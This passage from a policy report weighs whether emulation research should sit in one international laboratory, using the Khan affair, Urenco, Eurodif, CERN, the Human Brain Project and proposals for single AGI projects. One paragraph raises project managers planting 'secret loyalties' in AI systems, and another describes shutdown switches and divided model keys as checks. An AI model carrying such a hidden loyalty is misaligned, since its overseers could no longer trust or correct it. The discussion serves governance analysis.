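Khan went back to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used the designs to start its enrichment programme. He also knew which European firms sold the parts. A British member of parliament said this was possibly the most important thing Khan had learned, since Pakistan could not make many of those parts itself (Hansard, 1979). In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland.

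The British file contains no sign that Khan took the job to spy. *Part 1* suggests that India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have changed his mind. If so, even a thorough check when FDO hired him would have found nothing, and only continued attention to his behaviour could have revealed the change.

### Warnings that went nowhere

One of Khan's colleagues, FDO's technical photographer Frits Veerman, became suspicious after Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on whether the state had wronged him, Veerman rang FDO's parent company anonymously twice in 1975 and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. In September 1976, after Khan had left, Veerman gave the details to managers with an officer of the Dutch security service present.

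In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's managers a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret items. Veerman later told the security service that one of the managers had suggested burning it. That October the company applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch ombudsman found in 1986 that his dismissal was not a direct result of his talking to the security service, but in 2020 the national whistleblowers' authority concluded that it was probably connected to his warnings.

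Dutch officials had been worried enough to have Khan moved off the centrifuge project in 1975, but Britain learned of the breach only four years later. In January 1980, British MP Tam Dalyell asked why it had taken so long. According to Hansard (1980), Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how well officials understood what Khan was doing. She could not discuss its findings because the Dutch had shared them in confidence.

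Another explanation for the Dutch inaction comes from Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, who said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go (Dawn, *‘Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request’*, 2005). In a 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one member recalled that the justice minister had found no source to support this. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address. The criminal file has since disappeared, so it cannot help settle the question.

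The official inquiry concluded that the security rules would have been adequate if people had followed them, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2004). Urenco then restricted knowledge of the technology to fewer people and began to interview staff when they joined and left. The security service vetted everyone in a sensitive post.

The Dutch public learned the facts much later. The version of the inquiry that parliament received in 1980 left out an advanced centrifuge that Khan had been able to copy. Ministries released the report itself, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*, in December 2005.

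Better rules in the Netherlands did not stop the same secrets from leaking in Germany. Around 1989, engineers who had worked for MAN, a German contractor to Urenco, supplied secret centrifuge designs to Iraq. A German court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999.

### Machines that their users cannot open

Urenco has since supplied plants in other countries without teaching their owners how the centrifuges work. Under this "black box" arrangement, the manufacturer builds, installs and repairs the machines, and the plant's own staff control only what goes in and comes out. The three Urenco governments must also consent. A 1992 treaty allowed them to approve a plant in New Mexico (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). A similar agreement let France replace its old enrichment plant with one that uses the same centrifuges.

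Both plants have run for more than a decade. But the United States and France already had nuclear weapons when they took the machines, so neither had much reason to open one for military purposes. The arrangement hasn't yet been tested with a host that badly wants the technology.

An emulation laboratory could use sealed equipment in a similar way. Visiting scientists might question a finished emulation without being able to copy it. Sealing would work much less well while the science was unfinished, because researchers looking for the brain's learning rules have to examine their models closely and would remember what they found.

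### Iran's stake in a French plant

France had kept its technology from its partners since the 1970s. It built the Eurodif enrichment plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, with money from Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. The partners were entitled to shares of the uranium, but France ran the plant and let none of them see the key components. Iran joined in 1975, under the shah, with an indirect stake of 10%, and lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion.

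After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the shah's nuclear programme, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for the loan back. Eurodif demanded compensation for the broken contracts, and a French court froze the money. Iran then revived its nuclear plans and wanted its share of the uranium, but France refused to deliver any.

France began to repay the loan in November 1986, while groups close to Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon. The two governments reached a final settlement in December 1991. France returned about $1.6 billion in all, including interest. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but got no uranium.

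Iran had backed out first, so this was not simply a case of a host cheating its partner. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, does not mention the refusal. It describes Iran, like Italy, as a country whose nuclear power plans had shrunk and that no longer needed its full share. But Iranian officials have cited Eurodif for decades as proof that they cannot depend on foreign fuel.

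In 1987, before the dispute was over, Iran started buying centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network. It thus obtained secrets that had leaked from Urenco, although Eurodif had kept its own secrets from Iran. Iran probably wanted more than fuel for power stations, since it was also at war with Iraq. But France's refusal gave it a respectable public argument for enriching uranium at home.

### What the 2005 expert group concluded

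Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had commissioned the report in June 2004, a few months after Khan's confession. He wanted to know whether countries should enrich uranium and handle spent fuel in jointly owned plants, and the experts compared such plants with national plants under inspection. The report is often called INFCIRC/640, after its document number.

The experts thought joint ownership would make declared plants safer. With fewer and larger plants, the IAEA could watch each more closely on the same budget, and thieves would have fewer targets. Staff from several countries would also watch one another and make it harder for the host to misuse the plant. They suggested that the IAEA might then be able to inspect less.

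The Khan affair makes the suggestion to inspect less hard to accept. A colleague noticed Khan's behaviour and reported it, but their employer had little interest in pursuing it and the other two governments heard nothing. Foreign colleagues can give inspectors additional warnings, but they are a poor substitute for inspection.

The experts also saw risks in a joint plant. Training more people from more countries would spread the technology. If the host did not already have the technology, the plant would give it an innocent reason to buy parts and train specialists, and would make uranium traces from a secret plant nearby harder to distinguish from its own. The report therefore recommends sharing as little sensitive technology as possible. It describes Urenco as a good model for partners that already have their own technology and Eurodif as a better one for those that do not.

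The experts called the worst case "breakout", in which the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant alone. One way to reduce this risk is to choose a host that already has the technology and so gains less from a seizure. Another is to give the site a special legal status that limits the host's authority there. An emulation treaty could not easily use the first approach, because the countries that know most about AI are also the ones whose rivals would most object to their gaining another large computer.

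Countries would also have to be confident that joint plants would supply them reliably. The experts found that the market already supplied fuel reliably, but they accepted that a government might cut off a customer for political reasons. They recommended back-up suppliers, with the IAEA as a possible guarantor. If a reserve consisted only of promises from supplier states, the uranium would remain "in precisely those countries that are trusted least" by the customers. UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023) also lists political manipulation as a concern.

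The experts recommended voluntary projects. A ban on national plants would take away a right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members, and they doubted that countries without nuclear weapons would give it up unless the nuclear powers accepted the same limits and disarmed further. Plans for joint plants in the 1970s and 1980s had failed mainly because governments could not agree on the conditions for taking part. A compulsory single laboratory for emulation would have to overcome the same objection, although national laboratories would be easier to ban before anyone had built them.

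### Which dangers more sites would reduce

More sites increase the danger from insiders if each site does the whole job, because each needs its own people with full access. At Urenco, contractors in two countries leaked similar secrets. Dividing the stages of the work among sites gives each insider less to copy, as it did at Oak Ridge. But somebody has to put the stages together, and people who change jobs, as Fuchs did, can learn about more than one stage. A single emulation laboratory could still separate the teams that scan tissue from those that study learning, and most of its staff would never need to know the learning rules.

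Background checks have the worst record of the safeguards, since Fuchs passed one and Khan's employer treated Khan as if he had passed one too. Mixed crews noticed trouble more reliably than their managers acted on it. At an emulation laboratory, a worried colleague should be able to report to inspectors from several countries at once, so that no single employer or government could suppress the warning.

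Seizure by a host is the hardest danger to judge, because no host has forcibly taken over a jointly owned enrichment plant. More sites might deter it, and the 1946 atomic plan proposed a strategic balance between host states for that purpose, but this has never been tested either. Immunity agreements, which bar a host's officials from entering an international site without permission, work only if the host chooses to honour them. Embassies have similar protection, yet militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and Iran's new leaders supported them. Immunity can also protect an insider, since the host may be unable to prosecute a staff member unless the organisation agrees.

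Splitting control of the technology looks more promising, but it would be a weak defence for an emulation laboratory. After a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco designed its plants in Britain, made centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its research in Germany. The 2005 experts thought that a country that left could keep its existing plant running but would have great trouble making new centrifuges. A host that seized an emulation laboratory, however, would want the chips already in the building.

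The sixty American Thor missiles that British crews operated in eastern England from 1959 to 1963 are a closer precedent. Launching one required a key from a British officer and another from an American. The members of an emulation laboratory could each hold part of a digital key needed to run the computer. The lock would have to be built into the chips, because otherwise the host could move them to another machine and run them without the key.

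Exclusion by law is better documented than seizure, and in these cases having more sites clearly helps the excluded partner. Britain could fall back on Canada, whereas Iran had no share in any other plant. Britain had already given its scientists' ideas and Iran its money, so they had little left to withhold. Urenco's members depend on one another continuously, which gives each of them some protection, and their ratified treaty requires a year's notice from any member that wants to leave. No ratified treaty backed Roosevelt and Churchill's promises, and Eurodif rested on French law, which France could change. An organisation's members, as well as the host, can exclude a partner, as CERN's did when they voted Russia out.

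Partners who mistrust the host usually want a second source. The Congressional Research Service (2012) lists several such proposals, including a German plan for a "sanctuary" where the IAEA would oversee an enrichment plant outside any one country's control. The plant was never built, but the IAEA did set up its own uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, under an agreement that protects it from the host's authority, and finished stocking it in 2019. No serious dispute with the host has yet tested that agreement.

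An emulation laboratory could hold encrypted copies of its brain maps and models in several countries and divide the keys among its members. This would reassure members that the results could survive a dispute with the host, although the members would need another large computer to use them. A second working laboratory would reassure them more, but it would give a second government a computer capable of forbidden AI training.

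## Scientific diversity and speed at CERN and the Human Brain Project

A second laboratory would also help the science, since its staff could catch the first one's mistakes and try ideas that the first had turned down. A common objection to a single laboratory is that research narrows and slows when one management decides what everybody works on. Two large European projects help test this objection. CERN put its biggest experiments on one machine and still kept rival teams. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, had partners across Europe but provoked a revolt by neuroscientists who thought it too narrow.

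### Why physicists share one machine

Particle physicists study what matter is made of by smashing particles together at nearly the speed of light. Higher energies need bigger accelerators, and after the Second World War no European state could afford to keep up with the United States on its own. Twelve countries signed CERN's founding treaty in 1953. *An Intergovernmental Organization* (Gröniger-Voss, 2007) adds that they also wanted to restore peaceful cooperation and stop their physicists leaving for America. CERN now has 25 member states, and its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, fills a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long. Five countries that each built a ring a fifth as long could not have matched its results, because smaller rings reach lower energies.

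CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. Contributions depend on national income, and a state loses its vote if it owes more than about two years' contributions. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and the choice of director-general need two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The United States and China would probably demand more than one vote in 25 at a laboratory with 20,000 AI chips.

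The convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Members therefore have little reason to suspect one another of hiding anything there. But nobody designed CERN to verify a ban, though people who propose a "CERN for AI" often treat it as a model. Members may do the same physics at home, no inspector looks for undeclared accelerators, and a state can withhold information it considers sensitive for its security. CERN's seventy years of cooperation are therefore no evidence that inspectors at a shared laboratory would notice diversion.

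### What Switzerland and France agreed to

The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955) bars Swiss officials from entering CERN's site without the director-general's consent, and bars the state from searching, requisitioning or confiscating CERN's property. It also requires Switzerland to admit the members' representatives, however bad its relations with their governments, and anyone else whom CERN officially invites. So a host bound by these terms could not quietly exclude a partner by refusing visas.

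The agreement has two large exceptions. Switzerland may take any precautions it needs for its own security, and has to consult CERN only as quickly as circumstances allow. Either side can also end the agreement with two years' notice if talks on revising it fail. Neither exception has caused much trouble for CERN, which is a physics laboratory. But the host of an emulation laboratory could plausibly argue that a computer capable of forbidden AI training threatened its security, and the security exception would then permit the seizure that the other members feared.

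CERN expanded into France in 1965, and by 2007 more than four-fifths of its land was on the French side. France and Switzerland provide the land free of charge. The United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016) allows either country to send in its emergency services without asking after a serious accident or fire, and to take command if it believes its own security is at risk.

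The collider's tunnel runs under both France and Switzerland, so neither country could seize a complete accelerator. Splitting an emulation computer across a border would not give the same protection, because a host country that seized half of 20,000 H100s could still reach the draft pause agreement's training limit in about 28 hours.

### Two detectors on one ring

The collider's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record collisions at different points on the ring. Both can look for the same particles, but they use different magnets and sensors, and separate teams built them and analyse their data. On 4 July 2012 both teams announced a new particle about 133 times as heavy as a proton. It was the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. Each team had reached, or very nearly reached, the field's usual standard for a discovery, which is a chance of about one in 3.5 million that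 background noise alone would produce a signal that strong. A fault in one detector could hardly have produced the same signal in the other.

Agreement between the teams does not always mean a result is real. In December 2015 both reported a slight surplus of photon pairs that hinted at another particle, about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it, but the surplus disappeared when the teams collected more data in 2016. Separate detectors protect against faulty equipment and analysis, but chance can still produce a similar false signal in both.

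They also depend on the same accelerator. In September 2008 a faulty electrical connection between two magnets wrecked part of the ring, and neither team had any collisions to study for 14 months. Physicists elsewhere could carry on because Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a competing accelerator until 2011. Two days before CERN's announcement, Fermilab's teams reported weaker evidence of the same particle. A single emulation laboratory would have no such rival.

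The rivalry lasts partly because most of the teams' money comes from outside CERN. Universities and national institutes paid for most of the detectors, with CERN contributing 20% of the cost. They also employ most of the scientists who use the detectors, so a director-general who disliked one team's approach could not simply cut its salaries.

An emulation laboratory could copy this arrangement by letting members fund competing teams, but security would suffer. Euromaidan Press' *CERN severs Russian science ties, three years after Ukraine invasion* reports that CERN has 3,000 staff and 17,000 guest researchers, from 110 countries. CERN can easily admit so many people with outside employers because it publishes everything. An emulation laboratory would have far fewer visitors because the field is so small, but each of them might take home knowledge of a learning rule.

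### How CERN ended cooperation with Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN, but about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks. In December 2023, CERN (2023) announced that it would let its five-year cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. Russian scientists employed by institutions outside Russia could stay.

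Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that about 90 people had found such jobs in Europe or the United States. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. CERN also gave priority to people who were essential to the accelerator or experiments. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but kept access to their data for a year so that they could finish their theses.

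The remaining partners took over the Russians' tasks and had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to run the experiments, less than 0.2% of CERN's budget. They also had to replace 50 million francs' worth of equipment and other contributions that Russia had planned for upgrades. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's research director, thought most of the know-how had been handed over but said there might be "exceptions where science will suffer". A large laboratory can evidently lose an important partner without much damage to its work if it has almost three years to prepare.

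The break was less complete than the announcement suggests. Several hundred of the original 1,000 scientists belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation near Moscow that gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reported that 13 of CERN's 23 members voted to end cooperation with JINR too, short of the two-thirds they needed. JINR's existing work at CERN continues, but its newer staff cannot join it.

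Russia also remains a partner in ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France. According to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026), Europe still relies on Russian expertise and technology there. ITER apparently cannot replace Russia's contributions as easily as CERN could. This dependence protects Russia's place in the project, as dependence also protects partners at Urenco.

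Expulsion would be riskier in emulation than in physics. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs Russia's Kurchatov Institute, called the scientists' return from CERN "a gift". A state expelled from an emulation laboratory would lose its share in the legal project and, at the same time, get back people able to staff a clandestine site.

### The Human Brain Project and its critics

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 under Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who had been building detailed computer models of rat brain tissue since 2005. The European Commission expected the project to cost about €1.19 billion over ten years. It mainly aimed to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer by combining what biologists knew about neurons and their connections into one model. The project had 113 partner organisations, but a three-member executive committee led by Markram held much of the power.

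On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They argued that many laboratories had stayed out from the start because the approach was "overly narrow", and that the project was becoming narrower. Its plan for the next phase removed a neuroscience subproject and the 18 laboratories in it. They also criticised the project's management, inflexibility and lack of openness. Unless the Commission acted, they wanted it to spend the money on grants to individual researchers, and they threatened to boycott the part of the project that relied on national funding. More than 800 scientists eventually signed, according to *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* (Theil, 2015).

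The project's board appointed mediators under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research centre. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* describes a committee of 27 scientists, all but two of whom agreed with the critics on almost every point. Their report of March 2015 blamed the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). The report recommended dividing the grand simulation into smaller models, each of a particular part or function of the brain. The mediators also wanted the project to restore the research on thought and behaviour that it had cut.

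The board had already voted in February to dissolve the executive committee, and a 22-member governing board replaced it. Zachary Mainen, one of the critics, told Science|Business in *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* that the practical effect was still unclear. Reform also cost money the project did not have. Research Professional News reported that the mediators had warned of financial pressure, because the project's aims were widening while EU funding fell and national agencies hesitated to join.

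By 2020 the main goal had become a shared online platform for brain research, now called EBRAINS. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a whole human brain. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), by a panel of outside scientists, nevertheless praised its digital brain atlases, simulation tools and brain-inspired computer chips. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* quotes the panel's view that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields. Much of this praise is for tools that many groups can use, which is closer to what the critics wanted than to Markram's original plan. Nobody can tell what the same money would have achieved as individual grants.

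The dispute is good evidence that a large project can become scientifically narrow. This happened because a few people controlled the plan and the money, not because of geography, since the laboratories were scattered across Europe. A single operator with five sites could therefore make the same mistake as a single laboratory.

The critics also had other grants and their own laboratories, so a boycott was a serious threat, and funders could compare the project's results with those of other groups. Scientists who fell out with the only lawful emulation laboratory would have to give in or leave the field.

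### How scattered laboratories mapped the fly

For the fruit fly map, by contrast, one laboratory imaged the brain, and a few hundred people in dozens of others corrected and labelled the wiring through FlyWire, an online platform. Digitising the wiring took about five years. At Schons's rate of $100 per neuron, the map's 139,255 neurons would have cost about $14 million. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, so the corrections alone would have taken one person 23 to 35 years, working full-time.

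Fourteen million dollars is about 2% of what the Human Brain Project spent, but the comparison is too favourable to the fly project. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a wiring map is not a working model. The fly consortium was also more centralised than it looks, because its members divided the labour but all worked on the same images and the same platform. Outsiders could then use the result without asking permission. In 2024, for example, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the wiring to model how a fly responds to sugar.

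Better evidence for diversity comes from the falling cost of mapping a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a complete mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and take up to 17 years, mostly because people would have to correct the tracing by hand. Schons now thinks that about $100 million and five years might be enough. He credits three advances:

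- expansion microscopy, which came from a university laboratory in 2015
- coloured protein "barcodes" that make neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart, from the nonprofit E11 Bio
- tracing software from Google Research that cuts human correction about eightyfold

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain this way yet, so the new figure is a forecast. Still, none of the three was available to a planner when the Human Brain Project started in 2013.

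A single laboratory for human emulation could adopt inventions like these if other people remained free to make them. That is an argument for limiting its monopoly to human brains, so that outsiders could go on improving methods with mice and flies. If the treaty also covered animals, the laboratory would have to come up with nearly all the new methods itself.

### Five approaches with a 20% chance each

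To illustrate the possible value of diversity, suppose five teams try different ways of finding the brain's learning rules, and each has a 20% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A laboratory that backed only one approach would have a 20% chance. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real odds, but they help show which assumptions matter.

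Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. All five teams might need recordings that no existing instrument can make. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an obstacle that would stop every team. Each team must then have a 40% chance of success without the obstacle to keep its overall chance at 20%. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%. If the obstacle is 75% likely and each team's overall chance is still 20%, the chance of at least one success falls to 25%, only slightly better than with a single team.

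Splitting a budget also lowers each team's chance of success. If a team's chance drops from 20% with the full budget to 5% with a fifth of it, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five teams succeeds. If each team's chance fell below about 4.4%, it would be better to give all the money to one approach. A collider is an extreme case, because a fifth of the money would have almost no chance of finding the Higgs boson.

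| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One approach with the whole budget | 20% |
| Five independent approaches at 20% each | 67% |
| The same five, with a 50% chance of a common obstacle | 46% |
| The same five, with a 75% chance of a common obstacle | 25% |
| Five independent approaches at 5% each | 23% |
| Five at 20% each, after managers cancel three | 36% |

None of this depends on where the teams work. Five rival teams in one building would also reach 67% if they really chose their own methods. The danger is that the managers lose patience, as the Human Brain Project's managers did with the neuroscience they cut. The last row shows the loss from cancelling three approaches. A single site also adds a risk shared by all its teams. A 10% chance that a fire, a seizure or a quarrel among members closes the laboratory would lower the 67% to about 61%, a modest loss and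 much smaller than the one from cancelling teams.

By the same arithmetic, spreading the work across more laboratories makes a leak more likely. If each of five separate laboratories has a 5% chance of losing a dangerous result to theft, the chance of at least one such theft is 23%.

### Work too large for scattered grants

Supporters of large projects reply that small teams cannot do some of this work. Schons complains that brain research is "siloed across decentralized academic labs" and wants to turn it into an industrial process. He would start with about $100 million for small animals, then spend roughly $1 billion on a mouse emulation and tens of billions on a human one. Schons and his colleagues estimate in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years. A human emulation would cost several times that, so ordinary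 research grants could not pay for it.

The reply is convincing about money and staff, especially for scanning, which would take 16,000 microscope-years of work. Keeping the equipment together after each brain would also save money. Schons expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars and later ones only tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be paid for.

But a big programme can be spread across several sites. Each microscope works on its own piece of tissue, so four halls with 4,000 microscopes each could scan a brain as fast as one hall with 16,000. They would need common standards and a reliable way to combine their images. Industry already coordinates work in this way. CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* describes how more than twenty firms in some ten countries made the parts for the collider's 1,232 main magnets.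 The cost of scanning therefore justifies a single budget and perhaps a single operator, but not a single site.

### Which parts of emulation resemble an accelerator

The computer that runs a human emulation is the closest equivalent to CERN's collider. The Fudan model ran far slower than real time mainly because the links between its chips were slow, so five computers with 4,000 chips each, in five countries, could not together run one emulation at full speed. Sharing one computer would not have to make the science less diverse, because rival teams could take turns running their own models on it, much as ATLAS and CMS share one collider.

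Two human emulation teams would need a fair way to compare their models. A small example exists for zebrafish. In 2025, researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia published recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva as a public test of how well models could predict the neurons' activity. The human emulation teams could likewise try to predict recordings that neither had seen. But if both built their models from the same scan, they would inherit its errors, so a proper cross-check would need at least two brains.

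Scanning is more like manufacturing. Once the instruments work, it mainly needs money, floor space and quality control, and a second site would add speed and a backup but few new ideas. Tracing is in between. It needs large computers, but the fly map's proofreaders worked from all over the world, and competing groups wrote the best software.

Recording the brain and finding its learning rules look much more like open-ended science. Researchers can record about a thousand times more neural activity than they could forty years ago, but they need a further increase of about 700 times to follow every neuron in a mouse. Schons thinks that may not happen until late this century, if ever. He hopes to infer activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, but calls the method speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". Nobody knows which approach will work, so this is where independent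 teams are most valuable and where a wrong choice by a single management would do the most harm.

The search for learning rules is also the work that critics of emulation most want controlled. Confining it to one laboratory by treaty would hinder progress more than confining any other stage of the research. Leaving it to ordinary universities would preserve scientific diversity, but most of the control would be lost.

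## Proposals for a single AI project and the risk of capture

Several people have worked out how a single project might develop AI, but nobody has done the same in any detail for emulation. Most of them focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Critics worry mainly about what the people in charge might do with a monopoly.

### How the proposed projects would work

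Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest monopoly. Only their consortium would be allowed to train an AI system with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in the draft pause agreement. The consortium would occupy one isolated and heavily guarded site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Staff would work in separate compartments, face prison for leaking secrets and promise not to do similar work after they left. A similar promise might stop an emulation scientist from taking a learning rule to a clandestine site, but only if the scientist's own government enforced it.

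Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how member states would vote, a large gap in a plan for the world's only AGI laboratory. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes the same consortium, promises "democratic oversight" of the technology. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead.

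In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, outlined a looser "CERN for AI". Companies and governments would first build secure chips and data centres together, then pool their safety research, and only then work together to make AI more capable. The United States would lead at the start, with its allies and the countries that supply chip-making equipment. China might join once the security measures had been shown to work. Brundage would not necessarily outlaw competing projects, because he expects the joint one to stay far ahead of them.

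*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, is more specific about power. It models the project on Intelsat, the international body that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Companies would do the work under contract, in data centres spread among the founders, with half the capacity in the United States.

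Scher and colleagues would start with a halt, without a joint project. Their draft agreement mentions a "globally-monitored AI development project" only as one possible condition for lifting the limits. Another is a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success.

| Plan | Who may do the work | Who decides | What it bans elsewhere | How members enforce the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
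| MAGIC | Researchers selected for expertise, security and nationality | Member states, by an unspecified rule | Training above about 10²⁴ operations | Cloud companies block large runs, members check one another, and a directory tracks chips |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | Companies and countries that join, possibly at several sites | Governments and companies, with public input and some people chosen at random | Perhaps nothing at first | Intelligence agencies watch outside projects |
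| Intelsat-style project | Companies under contract | Member states, with 52% of votes for the United States | Training of the most advanced models | Countries that refuse to stop lose AI-related trade |
| Draft pause agreement | Nobody above the limit during the halt | A council, initially of the United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ operations and some research | Inspectors monitor chips, and intelligence agencies look for hidden ones |

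Under the Intelsat-style rules, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders to pass a major decision, but it could block one by itself. China would be very unlikely to accept those terms for an emulation laboratory. Neither country could dominate the draft agreement's two-member council, though either could stop it from making decisions.

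### One Western project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the United States should merge its companies' AGI work or shut down all but the leading project. They tentatively prefer several projects, mostly because they fear concentrated power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, which can lead them to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect only a modest gain, because governments could regulate the race and competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and find faults in one another's systems. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models.

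They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No Western rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing in it. Its managers could more easily give its AI "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to favour whoever controlled it. No competition would force them to sell their best systems to the public. Rules could require them to share, but a monopoly can survive breaking such a rule, whereas a company that withholds its products may lose its customers. Some supporters of a joint project accept that it would concentrate power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which considers a US-led allied project, describes a move "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

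A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might also provoke earlier and more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the American government couldn't protect several projects.

They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks the risk is much higher might reasonably accept a greater concentration of power to reduce it. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

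### The case for fewer projects

Readers of the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, raised several arguments for a merger. One reader compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn containing both safe and disastrous AIs, so each extra project raises the chance of at least one disaster. Davidson replied that one careful project among several might also save the others by finding and sharing a reliable safety method. The reader doubted that companies would give away anything so valuable.

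Another argument was that merging projects could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from one merged project. With three projects, they would have to divide their effort, which might lower their chance to 33% for each, but they would still have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The reader invented these numbers, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact 33% figure. If the risk for the merged project is 50%, three projects would be safer only if the chance of theft from each fell below about 21%.

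For a given total of staff and equipment, a merged project also has less to protect, since it can use one set of software instead of one for each of three projects. Hadshar and Davidson had argued that a merger might attract enough new money to increase the total. They imagined three laboratories of 100 people becoming one of 1,000. For emulation, the reader's argument seems stronger. The field has few specialists, and merging laboratories would not create more. A large scanning programme would need about the same staff however many sites shared the work.

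One project may also be easier to stop than several, because fewer people have to agree. But the two smallpox repositories remain open despite decades of attempts to close them, so having few custodians doesn't guarantee that a project can be stopped.

The discussion also considered a joint project with China. The American government can regulate a race between its own companies, but not one between itself and China, so the risk of a race is a stronger argument for an international project than for a purely American one. Security is a weaker argument for an international project, because the countries most likely to steal from it would be members. One reader expected governments to run secret national projects alongside the joint one and pass along everything they learned from it. An emulation laboratory would have the same problem, since it is meant to bring rivals together.

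Davidson later wrote that he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six.

### How somebody could capture a laboratory

Capturing a laboratory means turning it, or its results, against its founders' purpose. The host country could do this with soldiers. Someone could also do it quietly, through the laboratory's votes, staff or technology, while the treaty remained in force.

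The most obvious danger is that a founding state takes over the project. To guard against American defection, Forethought would give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut down the data centres. It would also divide the encrypted AI models among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. Divided keys could protect an emulation in a similar way. A state could also do damage without taking over. Brundage points out that a member with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the joint one while its own caught up.

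The laboratory's own leaders might mislead the governments above them. Having many partners does not prevent this, since a few leaders held much of the power in the Human Brain Project. Brundage wants strong protection for whistleblowers, and enough openness among staff that somebody would quickly contradict a false claim by management. That openness conflicts with MAGIC's separate compartments, which would hinder spies but also leave fewer people able to expose a dishonest director. An emulation laboratory could let resident inspectors see across the compartments, which would make a director's dishonesty easier to detect but would also make the inspectors attractive targets for spies.

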